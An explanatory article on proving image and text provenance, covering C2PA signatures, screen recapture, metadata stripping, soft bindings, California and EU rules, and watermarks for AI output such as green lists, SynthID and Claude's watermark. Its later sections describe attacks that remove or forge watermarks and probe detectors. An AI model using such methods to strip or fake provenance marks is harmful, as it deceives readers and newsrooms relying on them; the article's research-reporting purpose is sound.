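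Better cryptography can't prevent someone from photographing a monitor that shows a scene. The signature covers the pixel values, which depend on the light that reaches the sensor. If the light from a monitor is similar enough to the light from a real street to produce almost the same pixel values, no check of those values can tell the two apart. Real monitors don't reproduce a scene perfectly, so a detector can look for the differences, but its result will be a probability.

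Apple's fraud model might catch photographs of monitors. It scores the physical characteristics of sensor data, which is a good way to catch pixels that never came from a sensor, but a photograph of a monitor comes from a real Apple sensor and contains real sensor noise. The model would have to detect signs of the monitor itself, such as the moiré patterns that appear when the monitor's pixel grid interferes with the sensor's. Gregory notes that Apple's paper does not specify whether the model does this, although specialist camera apps have checked for recapture for some time. Apple therefore gives no detection rate. Outsiders could measure one without knowing how the model works, by photographing a few hundred monitors in Reference mode and counting how many of the pictures Apple signs.

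Some developers suggest adding depth data to distinguish a flat monitor from a real street. The negative that Apple describes contains pixels, metadata and time bounds, but no depth map. Adding one would probably stop a forger from passing off a photograph of a monitor as a real scene. The forger could still project the picture onto a distant wall, beyond the range of a phone's depth sensor. The sensor would also need its own protected key, or an attacker could feed it false distances, as attackers already do with pixels in cameras that sign late.

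Location data might reveal that a supposed photograph of a flood was taken in a flat on the other side of the country. Reference Image doesn't use it, and Gregory counts this in Apple's favour because location data can be inaccurate and can endanger the photographer. It would also be of limited use against a determined forger, who could photograph a laptop screen at the claimed location.

The time bounds help a little. If the water rose at 14:00 and the signed picture must date from before 14:10, a forger had at most ten minutes to fake it. That limit would have been a serious obstacle when forging a photograph took hours of skilled work, but an image generator can produce a picture of a flooded street in seconds.

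Buchanan, writing two weeks before Apple's launch, expected that Apple's control over both hardware and software would make photographing a screen the easiest kind of attack. The objections that InfoQ reports fit that expectation, since they concern what a reference image proves rather than a break in its signatures. Apple has made digital forgery much harder, but anyone with the phone, a monitor and a tripod can try to pass off a photograph of a screen as a real scene. This leaves physical traces, which an expert has a better chance of finding in an uncompressed negative than in a JPEG shared on a social network.

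Developers also questioned whether the feature could be used to check people's identity, and recapture is a problem there too. Suppose a bank asks a customer for a signed photo of a passport. Apple's signature would show that an iPhone photographed something that looked like a passport, but the passport could have been on a screen. The signature is also designed not to reveal whose phone took the picture, which would protect Ana in a dangerous place but is a drawback for the bank.

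### Staging, framing and captions

Apple's paper starts from photographs whose role is "to prove that something actually happened", but its guarantee is only that a real iPhone sensor captured a real photograph at a specific time. Rechsteiner draws the same distinction, writing that a reference image proves where a picture came from, not that the subject is genuine. Many readers will miss the difference. Golaszewski and colleagues say that C2PA's advocates have sometimes promoted it as doing more than it does.

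A staged scene is the clearest example of what a camera cannot prove. Someone could flood a short stretch of road with a fire hose and hire people to wade through it. The camera would record what any bystander would have seen, and no better sensor would help, because the deception happened before the photo was taken.

Framing is harder to call a deception. Ana could point her camera at the one flooded corner of a dry street. The signed zoom boundaries may show that she zoomed in, but nothing in the record shows what was outside the sensor's view. If she crops the ordinary photo afterwards, the reference image still contains whatever she cut. A newspaper that receives both versions can compare them, but someone who sees only the cropped copy on a social network can't.

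A caption can mislead even when the picture is unchanged. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) notes that an image used as an illustration in one setting can look like evidence of a real crisis in another and affect emergency decisions. If a stranger posts Ana's reference image with a caption saying it shows a flood in a different town, the signature remains valid, and the image has no signed location to contradict the caption.

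Signing at the sensor does help against one common kind of false caption, the kind that presents an old picture as new. If Ana took her reference image in October, its time bounds rule out a caption that places the flood in December. To get around this, the stranger would have to photograph Ana's picture on a screen in December, which would give the new reference image a December date.

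## What survives when a signed file is edited, copied or posted?

Time bounds can expose a false caption only if they are still attached to the picture when someone reads the caption, and signed records are often lost before then. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials and posted it on eight social platforms, all of which removed the credentials.

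### Losing a record by accident

A JPEG file divides a picture into blocks of eight by eight pixels. For each block, it stores numbers that describe patterns of light and dark, rounded to save space. When a social network saves Ana's photograph at a lower quality, it rounds those numbers more coarsely, which changes the bytes so that they no longer match the hash in her manifest. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* that any re-encoding or format conversion has this effect.

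If the network left Ana's manifest in the recompressed file, a validator would report a mismatch, and her genuine photograph would look as if someone had tampered with it. To keep the record valid, the network would have to sign a new manifest, as C2PA editing software does, and record the conversion in it with the `c2pa.transcoded` action. Writing a new file that contains only the picture is much easier.

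*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) notes that social networks often strip metadata to save bandwidth and protect privacy. For example, a photograph's GPS data can reveal where the photographer lives.

Provenance records can disappear before a file is uploaded, through screenshots or the way someone saves it. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*, Sora's download button kept a video's credentials, but right-clicking and choosing "Save as" did not. In newsrooms, credentials are often lost in the editing software. In *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*, a Japanese report on a provenance conference in Tokyo, 小寺 (2026) writes that Adobe Premiere supports C2PA but specialist news-editing programs don't. Broadcasters would also need to upgrade their asset managers, video servers and encoders. The article advises them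 to measure how many credentials survive their own workflow.

### Removing a record on purpose

Deleting a manifest takes no cryptographic skill and, unlike altering one undetected, doesn't require the signer's private key. In a JPEG, the manifest is stored in its own segments, which ordinary picture viewers skip, so the picture looks the same without them. The forum post *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly* mentions that many websites will erase C2PA metadata for free. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) calls this a fundamental issue with C2PA, because a user can remove the record before posting a file to a platform that would have used the record to label it.

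When a file has lost its manifest, nothing in it shows whether the loss was deliberate. A forger's screenshot of an AI picture and a reader's screenshot of Ana's photograph both lack a manifest and any sign that the original had one.

### How many AI images start with a record

Many AI images carry no provenance record in the first place. Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) tested 50 widely used image generators, inspecting sample images, documentation and any public code for machine-readable marks. They found marks in 19 (38%). Twelve used metadata, which is easy to remove, and only five of those used C2PA. Eight used an invisible watermark, including one that also used metadata.

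Marking rates depended heavily on who ran the system. Eight of the ten companies that ran their own models marked their images. Only three of the fifteen apps and websites that offered other companies' models under their own brand did. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share and run AI models, two out of ten did. A company that licenses a model doesn't automatically get the marking that the model's developer uses in its own products.

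Nine systems (18%) also put a visible label on their images. Nemecek and colleagues cite that 18% as the share using C2PA-style labelling, but 10% used C2PA.

The most popular tools have since improved. In September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues generated 17 images and videos with ten well-known tools and found machine-readable signals in 15 of them (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026). These results may not apply to the small apps that did worst in 2025.

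### What platforms keep and show

A platform can read a manifest, use it to label a post as AI-generated, and still discard the manifest. Most tests have measured the labels. Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, ran two of these tests. The first, in October 2025, found that Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools. The second, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, followed in March 2026.

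| Test | What the testers posted | What the platforms labelled |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One Sora video on eight platforms | One post, on YouTube, in a description that viewers had to click to see |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 169 posts (33%) |
| Indicator, March 2026 | Over 200 files on five platforms | From 14% on Instagram to 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest |
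| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 17 files on four platforms, 59 uploads in all | 36 uploads (61%) |

These figures don't show a clear trend, because the testers used different files and platforms. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 synthetic images in March and 14 of 17 files in September, but the later test used one new account on one day. Still, Indicator's two audits were similar enough to compare, and every platform except Instagram improved between them.

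Many of the failures in March came from platforms looking for the wrong kind of metadata, as IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* explains. Meta's generator put its AI label in ordinary IPTC metadata, which Instagram read and LinkedIn didn't. LinkedIn read C2PA manifests, which Instagram apparently didn't. Pinterest read both, but recognised only OpenAI's manifests and missed Google's, which used a different version of the C2PA specification. IPTC recommends that generators write the label in both kinds of metadata.

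Some gaps remained in September, when neither TikTok nor YouTube labelled any of the OpenAI files, although the files had valid C2PA manifests and both platforms say they read C2PA data. YouTube did label a Luma video whose only mark was a visible logo, possibly because the platform now also uses its own detection system.

Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded their posts and found that most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools could find. Google's tool looks for a watermark in the content itself. TikTok was the only platform that consistently added a new signal to match its own label, in both the metadata and a C2PA record. If someone downloads an AI video from one of the other platforms and posts it elsewhere, the second platform will often have fewer signals that the video is AI-generated than the first did.

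Nobody had removed anything from the files before uploading them. In a separate sample of real posts found through keywords such as "flood" and "war", the researchers identified 43 deepfakes, only 14 of which had a platform label.

Platforms are now trying methods that don't depend on a surviving record. X is testing automated detection of AI posts (Hutchinson, 2026, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*), and Instagram is putting more of the responsibility for labeling on the people who post (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). Neither method gives the next reader a record to check, because automated detection is a guess based on the content and a poster's own label is an unsigned statement.

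### Finding a lost record again

A soft binding, C2PA's term for a watermark or fingerprint that leads back to a manifest, can reconnect a stripped copy to its record. For Ana's picture, it would work like this:

1. Her software hides an identifying number in the picture as a watermark, or computes a fingerprint.
2. It writes that value into the manifest, signs the manifest and sends a copy to a database, often called a manifest store.
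3. The social network recompresses the picture and drops the manifest.
4. A newspaper's validator reads the number from the stripped copy, or computes the fingerprint again, and sends it to the database.
5. The database returns Ana's manifest, and the validator checks its signature.

C2PA publishes an interface for these queries and a list of accepted methods. In September 2026 the list had 44 watermarks and nine fingerprints (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026, *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*). Most of the fingerprints are proprietary. There is no single database, and a company that signs records can run its own. Young and colleagues say researchers still need to work out the best arrangement, perhaps a central collection of many companies' stores or a decentralised one. Until then, the newspaper has to know which store to search, and if the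 company running that store closes it, the record is lost.

Even when the match is correct, the signature on the recovered manifest will pass but the hard binding will fail, because the newspaper's copy has different bytes. The binding fails whether the network only recompressed the picture or somebody painted a body into the water. A watermark that can survive compression may well survive the painting too. Somebody at the newspaper has to compare the picture with whatever the manifest provides, such as a thumbnail, which may be too small to show the change.

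A lookup can also return the wrong record, and with fingerprints the risk grows with the size of the database. If two unrelated pictures match by accident with probability *p*, and the comparisons are independent, a picture that isn't in a database of *N* pictures will match something in it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. At *p* = 10⁻⁷, that is about 1% for 100,000 pictures, 10% for a million and 63% for ten million.

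Kazempourradi and colleagues tested 35 fingerprinting methods on up to 98,985 images. At the same rate of one false match in ten million comparisons, the best method found 75.5% of the altered copies, and the best one licensed for commercial use found 65.0%. A larger database would need a stricter threshold, so it would miss more copies. Most of the false matches were near-copies from a product catalogue. For Ana, the equivalent would be a picture taken by another photographer standing beside her on the bridge.

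The built-in detector for TrustMark, an open-source image watermark, reported a mark in 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images, depending on the variant. The benchmark's advice is to check for the specific number that the picture should have, but a newspaper with a stripped picture doesn't know that number and can only look up whatever the detector returns. TrustMark's number was 61 bits long in these tests, so a falsely detected number would be very unlikely to match anyone's record, provided that such numbers are close to random. Two of the open audio watermarks have only 16 bits, enough for 65,536 different numbers, so a large archive couldn't give every recording its own.

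Using both watermarks and fingerprints helps, but together they recovered only 69% of the attacked image copies. They can also interfere with each other. Adding a watermark changed the fingerprint of 62% of images so much that ISCC, the only open fingerprint standard on C2PA's list, no longer matched them. Ana's software should therefore compute the fingerprint after adding the watermark.

These error rates cover accidental false matches, but people can also cause them deliberately. Researchers have altered pictures so that widely used fingerprinting systems, including Meta's PDQ, matched them to a chosen target. A forger could use such a match to attach a respected agency's record to a fake. The stranger who signed Ana's stripped picture could more easily register the new record in his own database. A newspaper that queried both databases would then get two valid records for one picture,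 and could only use the timestamps to tell which existed first.

### Proving an edit without showing the original

Even with a recovered manifest, the newspaper has to trust the editing software's claim that a crop came from Ana's file. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it, can remove the need for that trust.

Suppose Ana crops a bystander's face out of her picture and doesn't want to publish the original. Call the original P, the camera's signature S, the camera's public key K and the published crop P′. Ana's software produces a proof that it knows some P and S for which:

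- V(K, P, S) = accept, so the camera signed P
- P′ = f(P), where f is an edit on a published list, such as cropping, resizing or blurring a region

The newspaper needs only K, P′, the description of f and the proof. It learns that an accepted camera signed a larger picture and that Ana only cropped it, without seeing the bystander.

For years this took too much computation to be practical. PhotoProof, which Assa Naveh and Eran Tromer published in 2016, took about five minutes to prove an edit to a picture of 128 by 128 pixels, roughly the size of an icon. VerITAS, published in 2024 by Trisha Datta, Binyi Chen and Dan Boneh, handled pictures of 30 megapixels. Generating a proof took just over thirteen minutes if a device with little computing power, such as a camera, had signed the picture, and just over three minutes if a more powerful computer had signed it. Checking a proof took less than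 a second in both cases. VIMz, also from 2024, proved edits to 33-megapixel pictures with about 10 gigabytes of memory, which a good laptop can provide.

Much of the computation goes into proving that the signed hash belongs to the hidden picture. Standard hash functions such as SHA-256 are slow to handle inside a proof, so VerITAS uses a different method. Cameras that sign SHA-256 hashes today would need new software, and C2PA would need to accept the method.

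A proof also has to accompany the picture, so a social network can strip it as easily as a manifest. If the network recompresses the crop, the published picture is no longer P′ and the proof doesn't apply to it. The network could prove its own compression as one more permitted edit, but it would have to do so for every upload. For now, the technique suits a news agency that publishes a few important pictures on its own site better than a platform that receives millions. The list of permitted edits also needs careful thought, because a crop can mislead readers even when its proof is valid.

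### California's rule against stripping

California is about to make it illegal for large platforms to strip certain records. The state's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, originally covered only companies whose image, video or audio generators had more than a million monthly users. An amendment that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025 delayed those duties and added new ones for platforms and device makers:

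- **From 2 August 2026**, large AI providers must put a hidden disclosure in what their systems generate, let users add a visible one and offer a free public detection tool.
- **From 1 January 2027**, large online platforms must look for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, tell users when it reliably indicates AI generation or camera capture, and let them inspect it. They also may not knowingly strip it, as far as that is technically feasible.
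- **From 1 January 2028**, makers of cameras, phones and recorders must give buyers of new models the option of including provenance data.

In August 2026, Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reported that seven of the AI providers it checked had no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other providers' detectors recognised every image from its own company's generator.

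The platform rules apply to social networks, file-sharing sites, mass messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users, so smaller sites can still strip all provenance data. The rules don't apply to internet providers, or to services that offer only professionally made games, films or television.

The word "knowingly" could matter, since much of the stripping is a side effect of compression. But a platform named in several published tests would have trouble claiming it didn't know. Platforms have more room to argue over "technically feasible", although TikTok already attaches C2PA records to the AI videos people download from it.

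The ban on stripping also protects only part of a manifest. The Act requires platforms to keep system provenance data, such as the type of device or AI tool, but not personal provenance data, which someone could reasonably link to a particular user. This protects Ana if she is photographing somewhere dangerous, but it also lets a platform remove the identity assertion that connects her to her "no AI training" notice. It is unclear whether the notice itself counts as system data, because it describes neither the camera nor how the picture was made.

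The Act puts no duty on the people who post. If a forger uploads a screenshot of an AI picture, the platform has no signed provenance data to preserve.

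## Can a watermark show that content came from an AI model?

A screenshot of an AI-generated picture loses the manifest but can keep a watermark hidden in the pixels. Text depends on watermarks even more, because someone who copies a paragraph from a chat window doesn't copy a file that could carry a manifest. Young and colleagues note that C2PA metadata works for text only inside formats such as Office documents and PDFs.

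A watermark is less definite evidence than a signature, which a validator either accepts or rejects. A watermark detector estimates how unlikely a pattern would be in unwatermarked content, and someone has to choose the threshold for counting it as a watermark.

### Counting green words

The best-known text method comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random according to them. The watermark changes the scores just before the pick:

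1. The software hashes the previous token and uses the result to start a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which contains a fraction γ of the tokens, and a red list.
3. The software adds a constant δ to the score of every green token.
4. The model picks from the adjusted probabilities.

If δ is 2, the watermark multiplies a green token's odds against a red one by about 7.4. If "grey" is green, "overcast" is red, and each had a 50% chance, "grey" now has an 88% chance. But a green token that had a 0.1% chance against a near-certain red one rises only to about 0.7%, so the watermark rarely forces a wrong word into a sentence.

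The detector needs the hash function and the random number generator, but not the model. It rebuilds the green list for each token and counts how many tokens are green. Call that count g and the total number of tokens T. People who know nothing about the lists will use green tokens about γT times, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1 − γ)). The score is the number of standard deviations by which the real count exceeds that:

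z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

If a quarter of the vocabulary is green (γ = 0.25), a 200-token text would contain about 50 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of 6.1. A text with 90 green tokens therefore has a z-score of about 6.5. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at 4, which unmarked text should exceed about 32 times in a million. At that rate, a university that tested 100,000 essays written without AI would wrongly flag about three.

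Suppose someone rewrites the second half. The first half still has its 45 green tokens and the new half has about 25 by chance, so g falls to about 70 and z to about 3.3. The detector reports no watermark, although a model wrote half the text. Scattered changes lower z more, because each green list depends on the token before it, so replacing one token also changes the list for the next. If someone replaces half the tokens at random, g falls to about 60 and z to about 1.6.

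Longer texts are easier to detect because z grows with the square root of T. At the same rate of green tokens in the unedited text, an untouched passage needs 75 tokens to reach a score of 4, and one with its second half rewritten needs 300. A short social media post written by a model could therefore escape detection even without editing.

The 32-in-a-million figure assumes that tokens are independent, which isn't always true. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human-written article that repeats the name 30 times gains 30 green tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated pair only once. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) warns that the z-score is imprecise and produces more false positives than the formula predicts.

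In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' own test, with γ = 0.5, the detector identified 98.4% of about 500 watermarked texts of 200 tokens. In most of the texts it missed, the model had little choice of words, typically because it was reproducing a passage it had memorised.

### Claude's watermark and SynthID-Text

Unlike a green list, Claude's watermark does not make some words more likely than the model would otherwise have made them. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), it is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, and belongs to a family of methods that goes back to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

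When several words would fit, a language model normally uses a random number to choose among them. With the watermark, a secret key and the last few words determine the choice instead. Over many passages, words such as "grey" and "overcast" still come up about as often as before. Someone with the key can check whether the choices in a text match those the key would produce, and the more choices there are, the more confident they can be in the result.

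This method also needs several suitable next words to choose from. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" fits, so the key can't affect the choice. Factual passages therefore contain less of the watermark than ordinary prose, and so does code, where a different term might break the program.

### Watermarks in pictures

Google's picture watermark, SynthID-Image, uses two neural networks, one to add the watermark to a finished picture and one to detect it. Because the first network works on finished pictures, Google can use it with any image generator. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, reports that Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025. The watermark can also carry a payload, a short string of bits that might identify the model. A watermark that carries more data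 or survives more damage generally has to change the picture more.

Other schemes add the watermark during generation. Many image generators begin with random noise and gradually refine it into a picture. Some schemes hide a pattern in that starting noise, and the detector works backwards from the finished picture to estimate the noise. Others alter the generator so that everything it produces carries the watermark.

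A detection rate for any of these schemes means little without the false-positive rate. Gowal and colleagues compare systems at one false positive per thousand unmarked images, while many academic tests allow one per hundred. At one per hundred, a platform that scanned a million real photographs would label 10,000 of them as AI-generated.

### Secret keys and public detectors

Most watermarks have no equivalent of a signature's public key, because the same secret both creates and detects the mark. If a company published the key to a green-list watermark, readers could test any text. But a forger could use the same key to check whether an edited text still triggered the detector, or to write a text full of green words and attribute it to the model.

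Companies keep their watermark keys secret, and many also restrict access to the detector. A public detector helps attackers even if it never reveals the key, because they can submit altered copies and see which ones it still flags. Young and colleagues call these "oracle attacks" and recommend safeguards such as multiple watermarks or unique keys before a company makes its detector public. Gowal and colleagues mention limiting the number of queries. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) proposes an image watermark meant to withstand attackers who can query the detector.

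Secrecy makes the watermark much less useful to the people it is meant to inform. Most people can't test a text for Claude's watermark (Stellman, 2026, *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*). In early December 2026 the detector was still in private preview, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Regulators, police, news organisations, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and European civil society groups can apply to use it, as can some businesses that have to check their own output.

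Anthropic's key also can't show whether another company's model wrote a text. A newspaper with a suspicious letter would have to ask each company to check it, and if none found a watermark, the author could still have used a model without one.

### The impossibility argument

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, proved that under certain assumptions no watermark can withstand a determined attacker. They call a watermark strong if nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without making the output noticeably worse. A weak watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes, such as a limited number of edited words. The theorem concerns strong watermarks, and the argument goes like this:

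1. Watermarked outputs are a small share of all the good outputs a prompt could have. If they weren't, the detector would often flag work that the model didn't produce.
2. The attacker can judge quality, meaning that they can tell whether a new version answers the prompt as well as the original did.
3. The attacker can make small changes, and each has at least a modest chance of preserving the quality.
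4. These changes "mix". After enough of them, with the attacker rejecting any that lower the quality, the result has no statistical connection to the starting point.
5. The result is therefore as good as the original, and the detector will flag it no more often than it flags unrelated work.

The attacker doesn't need the key and doesn't need to know which watermark the company used, so secrecy is no defence against this argument.

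Zhang and colleagues defend the second premise by pointing out that judging an answer is usually easier than writing one, and that the watermarked model itself could be the judge. On small changes, they argue that watermarking already requires many equally good outputs to choose from. If a system of equations has only one correct solution, for example, an attacker can't vary the answer, but the company can't watermark it either.

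They also built the attack and used it on three text watermarks in Meta's Llama 2 model. It lowered the average z-scores from 6.2 to 1.6, from 8.2 to 1.5 and from 3.5 to 0.7. GPT-4 compared the texts from before and after the attack and rated the originals only slightly better, by less than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1.

The main reply, *Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025), tested the premises about mixing and judging quality. The researchers altered watermarked texts up to 1,000 times, then asked language models which of two starting texts each result came from. The models eventually identified the right one in all 4,555 tests, so the texts hadn't mixed. The best automated judge of quality scored 77 out of 100 against human ratings. The attacks removed the watermark 26% of the time, but only about 10% of the time when counting just the texts whose quality had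 survived according to human reviewers.

These results make the attack look much less reliable than it did in 2023, but they don't refute the theorem, which is conditional on its premises. An attacker also doesn't have to defeat the tracing test, because an essay can lose its watermark and still be recognisable as a version of the original. About a quarter of the attacks removed the watermark even though every text remained traceable. The finding about judges is a more serious problem for the attack, but Harel-Canada and colleagues tested models such as Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o as judges, and Zhang and colleagues had predicted that better models would make better judges.

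The theorem also guarantees only that the changes preserve quality, not meaning. That is enough for a student who needs any good essay on the French Revolution. It is less useful to a forger who needs a picture of a particular politician in a particular flooded street, because the changes might produce a different picture of equal quality.

### Watermarks that look like chance

Cryptographers have worked on what a watermark can guarantee when the attacker makes only limited changes. Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, aim for three properties:

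- **Undetectable:** without the key, no efficient test can distinguish marked output from unmarked output. This also protects quality, since a noticeable drop in quality would itself be a test.
- **Sound:** text that has nothing to do with the key almost never triggers the detector.
- **Robust:** the watermark survives a limited amount of editing.

An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recover it even if some symbols change. Christ and Gunn designed codes whose encoded messages look random to anyone without the key. A model can use such an encoded message as its source of randomness when choosing words, so its output contains a distorted copy of the message. Editing the output distorts the copy further, but the key holder can still recognise it if the total distortion stays within the code's limit.

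These codes don't contradict the impossibility theorem, because they assume a limit on how much the attacker changes, and the theorem doesn't. The guarantees can be strong within that limit. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) requires that a small number of edits never defeat the detector, even if the editor knows the secret key.

Real editing adds and cuts words, which is harder for a watermark to handle than swapping them because each addition or cut shifts everything after it. *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (2026) calls the theory for such edits "far from satisfactory".

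Robustness can also help a forger. If a watermark survives small edits, someone can add "not" to a marked sentence, and the detector will still find the watermark in a statement the model never made. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) reports that earlier undetectable schemes that prevented forgery weren't robust, and proposes adding a digital signature that tolerates small changes. The design has to define how large a change counts as a forgery, even though changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

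### Removing a watermark

A forger who has made the right fake picture wants to remove only its watermark. *MarkNull* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine ways of doing this on 20 SynthID-marked pictures from Google's Imagen 3. The attacks either regenerate the picture with another AI model or make small, computed changes to it. None required the key, access to the detector or knowledge of the watermarking method.

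Eight of the nine attacks removed the watermark from all 20 pictures, according to Gemini's verification feature, and the ninth failed on every one. The successful attacks scored between 1.2 and 3.9 on a combined measure of picture quality, while the failed one scored 4.1, so the best successful ones caused little visible loss of quality. Cao and colleagues also built a fast version of their own attack that takes half a second per picture.

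The test used only 20 pictures from one generator, so an attack that worked on all of them could still have a true success rate as low as about 86%. But eight attacks worked on all 20, so SynthID-Image can't be relied on against someone trying to remove the watermark.

A watermark can survive accidental damage but fail under deliberate attack. Across eight academic watermarks that carry a string of bits, JPEG compression left about 94% of the bits correct. Cao and colleagues' attack reduced that to 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The accuracy of one of the eight, an image watermark based on pseudorandom codes, fell from 100% to 51%. Its cryptography makes the watermark hard to notice without the key, but it doesn't stop someone from changing the picture by more than the code can correct.

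Success rates for removing watermarks vary a lot between tests. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) compared six attacks. One removed the watermark from 2 of 186 pictures and another from 334 of 500. The second of these had succeeded on all 20 of Cao and colleagues' SynthID pictures. The paper's main finding is that removal leaves traces that a detector can be trained to recognise. Cao and colleagues found something similar, although their fast attack was harder to spot. A newspaper could learn from such traces that someone had processed a picture, but not what information the missing watermark contained.

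*Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) describes an even easier method, which is to add a second watermark that can erase or mask the first. The last person to mark a picture can then plausibly claim to have made it.

Developers don't claim that their watermarks can withstand every attack. Gowal and colleagues write that perfect security is impossible and that Google has concentrated on making the main attacks difficult and expensive. They treat the watermark as one method alongside C2PA and reverse image search. Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove Claude's watermark completely but that replacing every word will. It adds that whether the text is still AI-generated is then arguable, which is reasonable if a person did the rewriting, but if another model did it, the text is still AI-generated.

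### Forging a watermark

Copying a watermark can do more harm than removing one. Removing the watermark from a fake picture leaves it unmarked, like most pictures on the web. But if someone copies an AI watermark onto Ana's photograph of the flood, a detector will flag her real picture as AI-generated. A mayor who had neglected the drains could then cite the result and call the flood a hoax.

Young and colleagues call this a "reversal" attack because it makes authentic content look synthetic or synthetic content look authentic. In *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (2025), Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues at Meta and ETH Zurich copied the watermark from a single marked image onto another, with no knowledge of the system that made the watermark.

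*PP-Mark* (2026) tested a similar kind of forgery against Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading, two academic schemes that hide the watermark in the generator's starting noise. With detectors set to flag 1% of unmarked pictures, forged watermarks passed 92% to 97% of the time on Tree-Ring and every time on Gaussian Shading. The attacker used the same image model as the target, which probably helped. On PP-Mark's own scheme, which is designed for public verification, forgeries passed less than 1% of the time, no more often than unmarked pictures. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one family of attacks, and the scheme's designers ran the test themselves.

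Linking a watermark to a manifest makes it easier to detect when the mark has been copied from another picture. If the copied mark contains an identifying number, a newspaper that looks it up will find the record of a different picture, and can see from the thumbnail that it isn't Ana's. If Ana's own manifest has also survived, the newspaper has two records that contradict each other. A watermark that only means "made with AI" gives the newspaper nothing to compare. Young and colleagues recommend that public tools show only high-confidence results, either from a valid manifest or from a watermark that leads to one.

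A watermark can mislead without being forged. A person could have an AI tool make a trivial change to a real photograph of a flood, such as removing a lamp post, and the tool might watermark the whole picture. Young and colleagues suggest that verification sites show which parts of a picture were edited, so that readers can see that the flood itself is unaltered.

### What European law requires

The transparency rules in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026, the same day that California's duties for large AI providers began. Stanciuc's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* (2026) explains that the EU rules apply to two groups. Providers, which build and supply AI systems, have to make sure that people can recognise the output as artificial. Deployers, which use those systems to publish content, have separate duties to disclose it. Deepfakes and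 AI-generated text on matters of public interest need clear labels, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling of AI-generated content* (2026). AI World's *Anthropic starts watermarking Claude's output* (2026) reports that systems already on the market have until the end of the year to comply.

The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 June, sets out practical steps for complying. Signing is voluntary, but companies have a good reason to do it because enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the Code, according to the Commission's *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice on Transparency* (2026). Anthropic puts the number of signatories at around 190.

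Critics have argued that a watermark must make writing worse because it influences the choice of words. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the Code, replied that quality suffers only in texts shorter than 200 tokens, or about 150 words (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, summarises the exchange). Detection also works worst on short texts, so watermarking them would reduce quality the most and give the weakest evidence that an AI model wrote them.

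Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the watermark to Europe. By December it listed 19 models with text watermarks, some released long before the law took effect. For six older models, Anthropic warns that the watermark may not be reliable if a developer changes the settings that control how random the word choices are. At the least random settings, the model nearly always picks the most likely word, so the watermark key can affect few choices. The text watermark doesn't identify the user. Claude also attaches C2PA manifests to the image files it creates, which anyone can check with a free tool.

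According to Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026), Google has marked Gemini's text with SynthID since 2024, and Claude's text watermark is a version of the same method. Google also offers partners a version of its image watermark, according to Gowal and colleagues. An attack on SynthID may therefore matter to more than one company.

### Models that people run themselves

A watermark only appears if someone runs the marking step. For text, the software that picks each word does the marking, and that software is separate from the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. When a company publishes the weights, anyone can download them and generate text with software that adds no watermark. Users can also skip image watermarks that a program adds to the finished picture or hides in the starting noise.

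Developers can build an image watermark into the weights by training part of the generator to produce it. Such a watermark is harder to switch off, but a user with the weights can retrain or replace that part. Article 50 can require the company that released the model to supply the marking software, but the company can't make users run it. This may help explain why so few of the Hugging Face systems in the 2025 survey by Rijsbosch and colleagues marked their images.

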